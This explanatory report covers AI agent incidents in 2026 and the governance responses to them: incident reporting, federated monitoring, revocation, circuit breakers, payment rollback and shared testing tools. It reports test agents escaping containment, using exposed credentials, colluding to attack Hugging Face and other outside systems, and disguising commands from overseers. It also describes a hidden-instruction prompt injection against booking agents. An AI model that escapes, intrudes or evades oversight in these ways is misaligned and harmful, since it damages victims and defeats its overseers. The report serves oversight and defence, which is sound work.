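Published figures for the Hugging Face attack range from one agent to tens of thousands, mostly because people were counting different things. The best estimate of the number of agents comes from researchers at the research non-profits METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) refers to "an autonomous AI agent", which makes sense because Hugging Face could recover the intruder's actions but couldn't see how many agents were taking them.

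| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the tests | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1,200 | Agents that took part in the main message board between 8 and 13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| 533 | Agents active on the board as the attack picked up, of which over 90% quickly joined it | Wijk and colleagues |
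| About 17,600 | Individual actions that Hugging Face recovered | Hugging Face |
| Over 80,000 | Scripts and other payloads that outsiders reassembled | Swarm traces |
| 3,700 | Names that agents gave themselves on the German wiki | Ars Technica |

The first three figures fit inside one another. The 533 seems to cover a narrower period than the 700, and 90% of 533 is about 480. The 3,700 refers to a different group of agents, which OpenAI had allowed onto the web, and one agent could have used several names.

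Wijk and colleagues warn that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts. They also found that agents had disguised some commands in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale. A developer's own logs are therefore an imperfect record of what its agents did. Logs kept by websites and victims provide a check, because the agent usually can't edit them.

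### What a common channel would have changed

Before the attack, a shared channel could have helped only if OpenAI had understood what it was seeing. It reported the software flaw to the store's maker on 6 July because security teams have an established procedure for reporting software flaws, but there was none for reporting that agents were passing notes and looking for a way out. OpenAI also writes that on 26 May its agents used six Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. A warning then would have given Hugging Face about six weeks to search its public pages for more exposed credentials before agents found another 14 there on 10 July.

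Sharing information after the attack would have brought a smaller but more certain gain. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could have sent technical details to a shared channel in a format that other companies' software could check against their own records. OpenAI might then have found the match that day, up to four days sooner than it did and before its agents gained further control of its own systems on 19 July. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only about its data.

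Other developers had similar problems that summer. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

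With a common channel, the first company to find such a case could have sent the others a short list of things to check, starting with whether their test environments were actually sealed. Those checks could have uncovered past incidents sooner. Regulators would also have seen a single industry-wide weakness in testing. Instead, the public learned of it through a series of separate announcements.

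### Pooling counts without pooling logs

Federated monitoring lets companies benefit from one another's data without handing over their logs. Each company runs the same search on its own logs and shares only the result. This is one way to carry out Chan's suggestion that companies pool anonymised data to spot systemic failures early.

The companies can even hide their individual results. Suppose companies A, B and C have found 1, 0 and 1 cases of an error. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its result and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 40, A and C choose 15, and B and C choose 72, they send the following to a coordinator:

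- A sends 1 + 40 + 15 = 56
- B sends 0 − 40 + 72 = 32
- C sends 1 − 15 − 72 = −86

The random numbers cancel out, so the coordinator gets a total of two without learning which companies had a case. In the earlier example, a total of two or more would trigger a closer look. The companies with cases would then have to identify themselves and share edited transcripts, because nobody can find the cause of an error from a count.

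This method has some weaknesses. A company can falsely report zero. If A and B share their results after the total is published, they can work out C's. The search also finds only what someone has thought to look for, and OpenAI's staff hadn't anticipated what its agents were doing.

Somebody therefore has to find the first case and describe it well. The Nightingale Collective did this for the wiki. According to Axios, Wiedermann-Möller then gave the group's data to his own AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the odd names and repeated phrases that the other agents had used. Volunteers could search only the public web. If a coordinator had sent the same phrases to AI companies and website owners, they could have searched their private logs and reported the number of matches.

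### Model deployment cards

Hadfield and colleagues propose a slower and more public way to pool information. AI companies already publish model cards, which mostly describe tests done before a model's release. After each financial quarter, companies could also publish a model deployment card describing how the model behaved after release.

| External measures | Internal measures |
|---|---|
| Misuse by users, and incidents reported to the police | Agents' attempts to escape |
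| Attempts to get round safeguards, and how many succeed | How often agents cheat or otherwise misbehave |
| The model's reliability and honesty towards users | Coordination between agents, including attempted collusion |
| What people use the model for | How many employees can access the model's weights, the numbers that make it work |

Developers could publish some of the information and share the rest only with auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues think the cards would be cheap to produce because developers already have most of the data. They also think a single company could start the practice and pressure others to follow, although a law might eventually require it.

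The internal measures matter more for the Hugging Face case, because a model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. A card for April to June would have been due just as the attack began. It could have included the forbidden internet access in May and the security alert in June, but only if someone had classified them as escape attempts. Even then, a quarterly card is too slow to stop an attack that lasts a few days. It is better suited to showing whether escape attempts are becoming more common.

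Comparisons between companies could also mislead readers. Suppose one company finds 40 escape attempts in 10 million runs and another finds 5 in 1 million. The second has the higher rate, at 5 per million against 4, although its total is lower. If the first company also searches twice as thoroughly, the true gap is wider. Cards would need a common definition of an escape attempt, the number of runs, and a description of how thoroughly the company searched, because otherwise a company could look safer by searching less.

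### Channels that already exist

Several reporting channels already exist, although none covers the whole path from a victim's complaint to a developer's fix.

| Channel | What it collects | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
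| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near misses, mostly taken from news stories | Everyone |

The agreement that the Forum's members signed in 2025 is the closest thing developers have to a common channel. But only members benefit from it, and these don't include Hugging Face or the hotels, airlines and universities whose websites agents visit.

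The EU requires companies to report "without undue delay". A code of practice that accompanies the law gives companies that sign it five days to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The legal duty may not cover the July intrusion, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release. Of the two models involved, the exemption fits the unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers in a version with more safeguards. The Commission gained the power to fine such companies only on 2 August 2026.

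California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the intrusion caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's tests were designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies. Fortune reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether the wiki case proved the need for mandatory disclosure. The definition of an incident may matter as much as whether reporting is mandatory.

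Figures on reporting are scarce. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index. Because the database relies heavily on the news, the rise may partly reflect greater press interest, and near misses inside companies rarely reach it. California's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. A catalogue compiled from inside companies would be more informative, and METR has started one. besthub.dev's *Can AI Go Rogue?* mentions 44 incidents that METR catalogued in a study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

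### Why companies keep quiet

Reporting an incident mostly benefits a company's rivals, which learn what to fix, while the company itself gets the bad publicity. It also looks worse than a company that had the same problem and never noticed it.

Lawyers are also cautious because a frank report can become evidence. Cailian Press reported that fifteen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve material about the Hugging Face incident. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty direct quotations from its models' reasoning, and it could remove any non-public information from their report. They write that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

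Outside investigators depend on companies' goodwill. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't judge how much it affected the report. The Decoder describes the access METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models involved. Few companies are likely to offer all of that to someone who might embarrass them, which is an argument for requiring it after the most serious incidents.

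### Confidential reporting on the aviation model

Aviation has had a partial answer since 1976, when NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can report the incident to NASA. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns, and publishes warnings. The system has received more than 2 million reports.

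Pilots have a good reason to report their own mistakes. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It also helps that NASA has no power to punish anyone.

Engineers and security staff are in the pilot's position when it comes to agents. The OpenAI team that saw forbidden internet access in May, or the staff on call in June, could have sent a few paragraphs to a neutral body without first persuading their managers that the incident was important. An analyst there might have read the report alongside similar ones from other companies and recognised the pattern.

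Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that run tests on this scale, so a report about "a leading developer's new research model" would practically identify the company. The neutral body might have to delay some warnings or combine several cases into one. It would also need to decide what the protection covers. It seems reasonable to spare an engineer from dismissal, or a company from a fine for a near miss, in exchange for the information. But excusing a company from compensating a hotel that its agents had harmed would leave the hotel to bear the loss while everyone else learned from the incident.

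### Too many reports, including false ones

AI makes convincing incident reports very easy to write, so an open channel could quickly fill with mistaken or invented ones. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a week, of which 20 are real. A filter that keeps 90% of the real reports and removes 95% of the others would pass on 18 real reports and 499 false ones, so only about 3.5% of the reports reaching analysts would be real. If each report takes half an hour to check, finding those 18 would take more than six analysts working full-time that week.

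Some false reports would be deliberate. A company could accuse a rival's agent of fraud to get websites to block it, and a fraudster could bury a true complaint under thousands of fakes. The operator could require evidence that is hard to invent, such as a signed request that an airline can check. It could also give priority to reporters with a good record, or wait for an unconnected party to confirm the problem.

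All of these measures favour established organisations. A cardholder has no signed request to attach, and the volunteers who found the wiki had no track record of such reports. A separate queue for newcomers would need a small guaranteed share of the analysts' time, but it would keep the channel open to the people who made many of the discoveries in 2026.

### Monitoring agents without monitoring people

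If companies pooled full transcripts to find rare errors, they would create a searchable record that police, employers and thieves would all want access to. It would show what millions of people had asked their agents for, including the kind of private detail that worries Flanagan.

Incident data can be dangerous even when it isn't about private individuals. Hugging Face's logs contained working credentials, and the company saw it as an advantage of GLM-5.2 that these never left its systems. Swarm traces removed credentials and personal information from its data before release, and also removed user names and repository names at Hugging Face's request. A shared database of raw reports would hold such material from many victims.

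Federated searches avoid most of this risk because each company keeps its own transcripts. When analysts need transcripts, companies could send only the minutes around the failure and replace names with labels. The searches also need limits, since a system that can count agents' escape attempts could just as easily be used to count users asking about abortion or a protest. Publishing a list of permitted searches and including outsiders on the committee that approves them would make such misuse harder to hide.

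Deleting logs quickly protects users but can destroy evidence. Researchers did not identify the activity of 13 May until September, and a universal 30-day deletion rule would have removed much of what they needed. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary transcripts early and keep records of security alerts, blocked actions and unusual network traffic for a year or more. This would work only if someone had flagged the right events at the time, and hardly anyone at OpenAI did so in May.

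## Cutting off agents and reversing their actions

Suppose incident reports show that a web page is hijacking booking agents and making them buy tickets for M. Keller. Revocation would withdraw the hijacked agents' identifiers or permissions so that others stop accepting them. A circuit breaker could pause other agents that may have read the page, and rollbacks could get the travellers' money back.

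### Who can revoke an agent

The traveller can withdraw the agent's permission at one airline. The airline can refuse the agent, but not on behalf of other airlines. The travel company can withdraw its signing key, which stops every instance that shares the key. A registry can stop vouching for the agent, which affects the businesses that check the registry. Card networks can cut off a whole company. Under its October 2026 rules, Visa can disqualify a firm that provides agent payments, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants.

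*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons besides fraud to revoke an agent's access, including the end of a task, a leaked credential and a change to the agent's model or instructions. It distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it, with the agent's records kept in both cases. This allows an agent to return after a false alarm and a court to find out what an agent did even after it has been retired.

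Chan writes that developers have good reason to offer their users controls such as revocable permissions. Airlines also gain by refusing fraudulent agents. But a registry that earns a fee for each agent has less reason to cut off a paying customer, and an airline gains little by warning its competitors about fraudulent agents.

### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

Each time an agent presents a credential, a hotel can ask the issuer whether the credential is still valid. This stops a revoked agent almost immediately but slows every purchase. Alternatively, the issuer can give out credentials that expire quickly and refuse to renew them for a revoked agent. The hotel then doesn't need to check with the issuer each time, but a revoked agent can keep acting until its current credential expires.

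The table assumes that a hijacked agent buys one ticket a minute, and that its provider runs 5,000 agents around the clock.

| Credential lasts | Longest time the agent can keep acting | Tickets it can buy in that time | Renewals per day for 5,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 1,440,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 60 | 120,000 |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 1,440 | 5,000 |

If revocation comes at a random moment, the average is half the maximum, or 30 tickets with hourly credentials and 720 with daily ones.

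*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the delay from a live check acceptable in most cases. But hotels may reuse recent answers instead of checking again. A hotel that reuses an answer for ten minutes could keep accepting an agent for up to ten minutes after it is revoked. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, therefore recommends that every answer include its source and the time of the last check. The issuer can also use the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework to notify other services of a revocation in close to real time.

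Chains of agents make the delay longer, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation along them largely unsolved. Suppose each agent can issue new one-hour credentials to other agents until its own expires. A revoked agent could issue one to a fare-finder at the last minute, and the fare-finder could do the same for a ticket seller. The ticket seller might still be buying almost three hours after the traveller revoked the first agent. A rule that no credential can outlast the one it came from would limit the delay to one hour.

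Issuers can also limit how many actions a credential allows instead of how long it lasts. If all sellers share one count, an agent with a credential for three purchases can make only three, even if sellers are slow to learn that the credential has been revoked. For most businesses, the best mix is probably a live check before an expensive purchase and short-lived credentials for everything else.

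### Orders already in the queue

Even instant revocation doesn't stop work that another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case that could easily arise with a flight. The agent reserves a seat and puts the order in a queue. The traveller then cancels the task and receives a confirmation. The agent's token is no longer valid and its program has closed, but another program that reads from the queue can still turn the reservation into a purchase. MCP and A2A don't prevent this, because both treat cancellation as a request.

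Zhu and Wang have each provider install a "fence" at the point of sale that refuses any purchase relying on the old permission. Shutting down everything the agent used would go too far, since the fare-finder may also be working for other travellers. Each provider also accounts for what it accepted before the fence went up. In their tests, which involved no outside providers, a late action got through when they only cancelled the task or only ended the permission at its source, but it failed in both runs that added a fence. If a provider won't reveal what it has accepted, the result is "indeterminate", and the traveller shouldn't assume that the agent has stopped.

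### Pausing many agents at once

After the stock market crash of 1987, the US Securities and Exchange Commission standardised circuit breakers for share trading. Today, US trading normally halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. A fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes something similar for markets where agents deal with one another. Possible triggers include a sudden jump in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking over an unusual share of a resource. The response would start with higher transaction costs or rate limits for the fastest agents, and could escalate to pausing all non-essential agent activity. Full activity would resume after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

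In the M. Keller fraud, a card network could pause agents' purchases of tickets in a name other than the cardholder's when they reached 1,000 an hour, if the normal rate were 200. Other purchases, such as hotel bookings, would continue.

Agents' own reactions can also make an emergency worse. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market whose agents sold automatically after a 3% loss. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half, because each wave of selling pushed more agents past their limit. The paper recommends that agents halt instead of selling, and that simple fixed rules trigger the halt, since one trading system based on language models took over four minutes to reach a decision. Booking agents should likewise leave existing reservations alone during a pause, because thousands of simultaneous cancellations would create a new emergency.

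A stock exchange can halt trading because every trade on it passes through its systems, but AI agents don't all act through one system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, distinguishes between agents governed by a single company, agents from a group of organisations that can agree on binding rules, and agents that meet on the open web, which no central body governs. In practice, the power to pause agents on the open web lies with the services they need, especially payment networks, or with a government that can give those services orders.

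Circuit breakers have the weakest commercial case of the three mechanisms, because they address systemic risks that few customers consider when choosing an agent. A payment network that pauses payments when its rivals don't will lose sales to them, but if it has to refund fraud victims, it also saves money by stopping fraud early.

### False alarms and deliberate triggering

Suppose a monitor checks agent purchases every minute and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so it would halt purchases by mistake about 1.4 times a day. If it waited for two alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, a false halt would happen about once in two years. But errors often aren't independent. For example, when concert tickets go on sale, purchases can look abnormal for an hour. Waiting for a second alarm also lets a real attack continue for another minute.

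An attacker could set off the breaker on purpose. A ticket tout might send thousands of fake orders through hijacked agents just before a sale, so that the network pauses everyone's agents while the tout buys by hand. Publishing the trigger makes this easier, but if it is secret, businesses can't plan for a halt or check that the operator treats agents equally. The operator could count the registered principals behind the orders rather than the orders, which would force the attacker to obtain thousands of identities. It could also pause a small group of agents first, so that an attacker gains less from each false alarm.

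A breaker can encourage the behaviour it is supposed to stop. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after traders seemed to rush to sell before the next halt. Agents that could predict a pause might similarly rush to make purchases before it began.

### Which actions can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by their effect on the outside world. A search changes nothing, so it doesn't need to be undone. Other actions need a second action to compensate for them, an approach that database designers call the saga pattern. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still owe a €40 cancellation fee, so compensation doesn't always restore the original position.

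| Action | What a rollback can do |
|---|---|
| Compare hotel prices | Nothing to undo |
| Hold a seat without paying | Release it, usually at no cost |
| Buy a ticket | Cancel it, if the fare allows, and refund some or all of the price |
| Send a passport number to a fraudster | Ask for deletion, with no way to be sure |
| Injure someone with a robot | Only compensate |

Chan and colleagues conclude that actions of the last kind call for prevention or compensation. An agent could, for example, ask for approval before taking any action in the bottom two rows, but it would need to know which row an action belongs to. Tools in MCP can be labeled as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that agents shouldn't trust the label unless they trust its source.

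Researchers have given rollback little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Even fewer works reverse effects outside the agent, such as payments. Restoring only the agent's memory can make matters worse, because an agent that no longer has a record of buying a ticket may buy another.

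### Chargebacks and who bears the cost

Card payments already have a widely used rollback, the chargeback. If a traveller disputes a €390 charge, the bank that issued the card investigates. If the bank accepts the complaint, it refunds the traveller and takes the money back from the airline. The airline can contest this with evidence. If it loses after the plane has left, it goes unpaid and can no longer resell the seat. An airline with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose its card-processing contract.

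Chargebacks work best when a stranger has used the card. An agent that the traveller chose is harder to classify. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide to US rules, explains that the answer depends on the type of payment:

- **Debit cards and bank transfers.** The law presumes that customers who gave an agent their payment credentials authorised its payments, even those outside its instructions. They stay responsible until they tell the bank that the permission has ended, so telling only the agent's provider isn't enough.
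- **Credit cards.** Customers can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant usually bears the loss.

Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks largely settled, but Chargeflow treats it as open because the official guidance on debit cards covers people such as relatives and co-workers, and regulators haven't yet applied it to AI agents.

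Goodwin also describes a mistake that no spending limit would catch. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the traveller's instructions but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that the instructions obviously required a usable ticket. But the airline sold exactly what the agent ordered, and may well object to paying for the agent's poor judgement.

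Merchants therefore have reason to resist easy rollbacks, which also make demand harder to predict, according to Chan and colleagues. Card companies have more to gain. American Express plans to cover its customers for errors by registered agents, and one of its executives said that customers' confidence would bring the company more transactions (Kubinec 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*).

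### How refunds weaken care, and what deductibles can do

If somebody else pays for an agent's mistakes, users have less reason to watch it and developers have less reason to improve it. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose checking a €390 booking takes time the traveller values at €3 and cuts the chance of an error from 2% to 0.5%. The check saves an average of 0.015 × €390 = €5.85, so it is worth making, but a traveller who expects a full refund saves nothing by checking.

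A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer bears. With a deductible of D, checking saves the traveller 0.015 × D, which exceeds €3 only if D is more than €200. A €50 deductible would encourage only checks that cost less than 75 cents. In the US, customers' liability for unauthorised credit-card use can't exceed $50, so a larger deductible could apply only to purchases that count as authorised. It would also be unfair to travellers whose agents obeyed hidden text they had no chance to see.

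A deductible paid by users gives the developer no incentive to reduce errors. Suppose a €1 million improvement would prevent 10,000 errors of €390 each, saving €3.9 million. A developer that bears none of the losses has little financial reason to pay for the improvement, but it would come out ahead if it bore just over a quarter of them. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance premiums and shared payments as well as deductibles. A premium that rose with a developer's error rate would charge the party best able to reduce errors across thousands of users.

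The American Express plan contains a mild version of this. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, customers must first try to return the purchase where possible, which takes some effort. The company may also reject claims based on vague instructions, such as "best" or "really nice". That gives users a reason to write clearer instructions, but it excludes many of the disputes agents are likely to cause.

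### What agent payment protocols provide

The most detailed public rules are in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which specifies a protocol that Google donated to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. Before leaving the agent to work alone, the traveller approves a signed "open mandate" that sets limits on the purchase. The payments company Eco explains that these can include a budget, permitted sellers, dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases. When the agent finds a ticket, it signs a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase. Ordinary software, not a language model, then checks the closed mandate against the limits.

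AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces the need for revocation. It also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent could break that rule, so the payment provider still needs to keep its own count of each mandate's uses.

On 13 November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that hides card details from agents, initially for US subscribers to the company's Pro plan. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within set limits. The table's account of Visa's rules comes from Chargeflow.

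| System | Spending limits | Proof of consent | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Set in the open mandate | Signed mandates and receipts | Supplies evidence, but no dispute process |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Planned | A security check for every purchase | Keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes |
| Visa's rules | The cardholder's instructions, with an expiry date | Consent and an identity check before the agent acts | Make the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions, with no new dispute process |
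| American Express plan | Controls in the company's app | Purchase instructions that the customer has authenticated | Would refund eligible agent errors |

Mastercard offers a similar record, Verifiable Intent, which links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the purchase. Such records would settle a dispute over whether the traveller approved €400 or €4,000. They are less useful for the one-hour connection, where everyone agrees on the instructions and the dispute is about what those instructions implied. The payment processor Worldpay says the division of liability between merchants, card issuers and agent platforms is largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond simple fraud.

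Card companies can also cut off agents on their own networks. American Express reserves the right to suspend or limit agent purchases at any time. But an agent that also has access to a Visa card could keep making purchases with it.

### Limiting agents' access to money

Hadfield and colleagues worry more about agents that accumulate money, either for a criminal or for themselves, than about wrong tickets. Payment protocols mostly standardise how agents pay, which doesn't address that risk. Hadfield and colleagues suggest compliance checks before an agent can make transactions, limits on the kinds it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

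As with registers, the main objection is that excluded agents could turn to cryptocurrencies. Hadfield and colleagues add that these have few barriers to entry, little oversight and no built-in way to reverse a payment. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a Coinbase protocol that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). x402 payments settle instantly, and customers have no right to a chargeback.

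However, FBT Gibbons notes that many stablecoin issuers can freeze or unwind transactions, usually after a request from a court or government. That could help the police stop a large theft, but it won't help a traveller who has bought the wrong ticket. Cryptocurrencies with no issuer, such as Bitcoin, don't have this control.

Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it. This could work for a mainstream booking agent, but a criminal could run a model modified to remove the training.

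The objection is therefore strong against a general ban, which would push honest users towards payments without refunds, but weaker against limits that depend on who is behind the agent. If registered agents can easily make small card payments, their users have little reason to switch. An unregistered agent could still use cryptocurrency, but it couldn't pay hotels and airlines that don't accept it. Banks have some reason to apply such limits because fraud costs them money, while companies that process stablecoin payments stand to gain from the agents that banks turn away.

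## Shared tools and test environments for agent safety

Revocation and refunds limit the damage after an agent buys the wrong ticket. Developers can catch some of these mistakes before the agent makes real bookings by testing it on a mock travel site. Shared tests are a best-shot good, so one good site could serve every developer, but somebody has to build it, maintain it and decide who can see the tests.

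### What a test needs

A test of an agent has four parts. The first is a task, such as buying a flight to Lisbon for under €400. The second is a contained environment for the agent to act in, such as a copy of an airline's website with no connection to the real one. The third is a record of what the agent reads and does, and the fourth is a scorer that determines whether the agent passed.

Containment is hard because a realistic test often has to give the agent dangerous tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data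 transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The record matters because a score leaves out most of what happened. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that turns an agent's transcript into a report with a timeline. The researchers tried it on a test of AI research skills that had generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would take a person roughly 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The report showed that the agents had concentrated on operational work and on writing up a paper, with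 little sign of a sustained effort to develop hypotheses, which a grade for the finished paper might have missed.

### One evaluation in Inspect

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running such tests. Its documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. A tester might want to know, for example, how often a booking agent obeys a hidden instruction to buy a ticket for M. Keller.

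1. **Dataset.** The tester writes 200 booking requests and describes the correct result for each. In half of them, the mock site contains the hidden instruction.
2. **Solver.** This is the procedure that produces a result. The simplest solver sends a model one prompt and collects the reply. Here, the solver is an agent that can browse pages and fill in forms.
3. **Sandbox.** Inspect runs the agent's code in an isolated environment. The tester puts the mock site there too and blocks access to the internet.
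4. **Scorer.** A short program checks the mock site's orders for a ticket in Keller's name. For less clear-cut questions, such as whether the agent properly warned its user, Inspect can have another language model do the grading.
5. **Log.** Inspect saves a record of each run, so the tester can read the failures and see where the agent went wrong.

Suppose the agent buys Keller's ticket in 7 of the 100 runs with the hidden instruction, and books the right flight in 91 of the 100 runs without it. The tester needs both numbers, because an agent that never bought anything would look perfectly secure by the first number alone. To test a different company's model, the tester changes one option in the command and runs the same file again.

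A perfect result would not prove the agent was safe. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An agent with no failures in 100 runs could still plausibly fail up to 3% of the time. To rule out an error that occurs once in 2 million runs, as in the earlier incident-reporting example, a tester would need about 6 million runs without a failure. Tests like this measure failures that someone has already thought of well, but incident reports are better at finding rare ones.

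### What laboratories save by sharing

Apollo Research, which began testing models for deceptive behaviour as a non-profit, switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, although it had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. Its *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) gives several reasons. Every laboratory needs secure sandboxes and a way to run many tests at once, so building these separately wastes effort. Apollo had also found it painful to convert its tests to its partners' frameworks.

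AISI says that METR runs its evaluations on a cloud platform it built on top of Inspect, and that other government institutions have also adopted Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

Inspect had over 50 contributors when AISI launched Inspect Evals in November 2024, and AISI now counts more than 240. Someone who fixed one error counts as a contributor, so the total shows wide interest but not how many people maintain the software.

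### Tools from companies and non-profits

Anthropic's Petri tests a model's behaviour by having another AI model play the user and make up the results of the tested model's actions. A third model grades the conversation. A tester can describe a travel site in a paragraph instead of building one, but the invented site may be inconsistent, and the tested model may realise that the site isn't real.

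According to Signal and Syntax, Anthropic announced on 7 May 2026 that it was transferring Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. The move makes Petri more useful to Anthropic's competitors, who might not trust a test that Anthropic could change.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million from technology companies and foundations. Its tools help online platforms find and review harmful content, so the tools monitor live activity instead of testing agents in advance. One of them, Osprey, began as Discord's internal software for spotting abuse, and it uses rules that staff can edit. A hotel chain could use similar software to flag forty bookings from one new agent.

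| Tool | Licence | Who paid at first | Who maintains it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT, which allows almost any use | The UK government | AISI, with outside contributors |
| Inspect Evals | Open source | AISI and partner organisations | A team at the non-profit Arcadia Impact |
| Petri | Open source | Anthropic | Meridian Labs |
| Osprey | Open source | Discord | ROOST, with outside contributors |

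These tools are less independent than they appear in the table. JJ Allaire, who founded Meridian Labs, created Inspect, and Meridian also supported Transect's development. This helps the tools work together, but it means much of the field relies on a small group of people.

### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

The largest public project in this area is Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aims to build tools that let agents deal with one another securely even when some are hostile. The table's grant sizes and expected numbers of teams come from ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026).

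| Track | What it pays for | Size of awards | Teams expected | First teams funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | A live competition between agents | £8 million initial prize pool, plus about £10 million to build and run it | One main partner | Three building partners |
| Tooling | Open-source agents and components | £200,000 to £2 million | 4–6 | 7 |
| Fundamental research | Theory and new security methods | About £2–3 million for a research centre, £100,000–300,000 for a smaller project | 3 centres and 4–12 smaller teams | 2 |

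The prize pool appears to be separate from the building contract. If so, the Arena will take about £18 million, or 36% of the budget. If the first tooling and research awards were at the top of every range, they would have cost £24.6 million, leaving about £7 million for running costs and later rounds, including one in 2027 to help organisations adopt the tools.

ARIA wants tools for four stages of a deal between agents. If a traveller asked their agent for a cheap flight and wanted to keep a medical condition private, one component would turn that request into precise rules. A second would negotiate shared rules with the airline's agent, and a third would design a secure way to carry them out. A fourth would report, with evidence, whether both sides had followed the shared rules.

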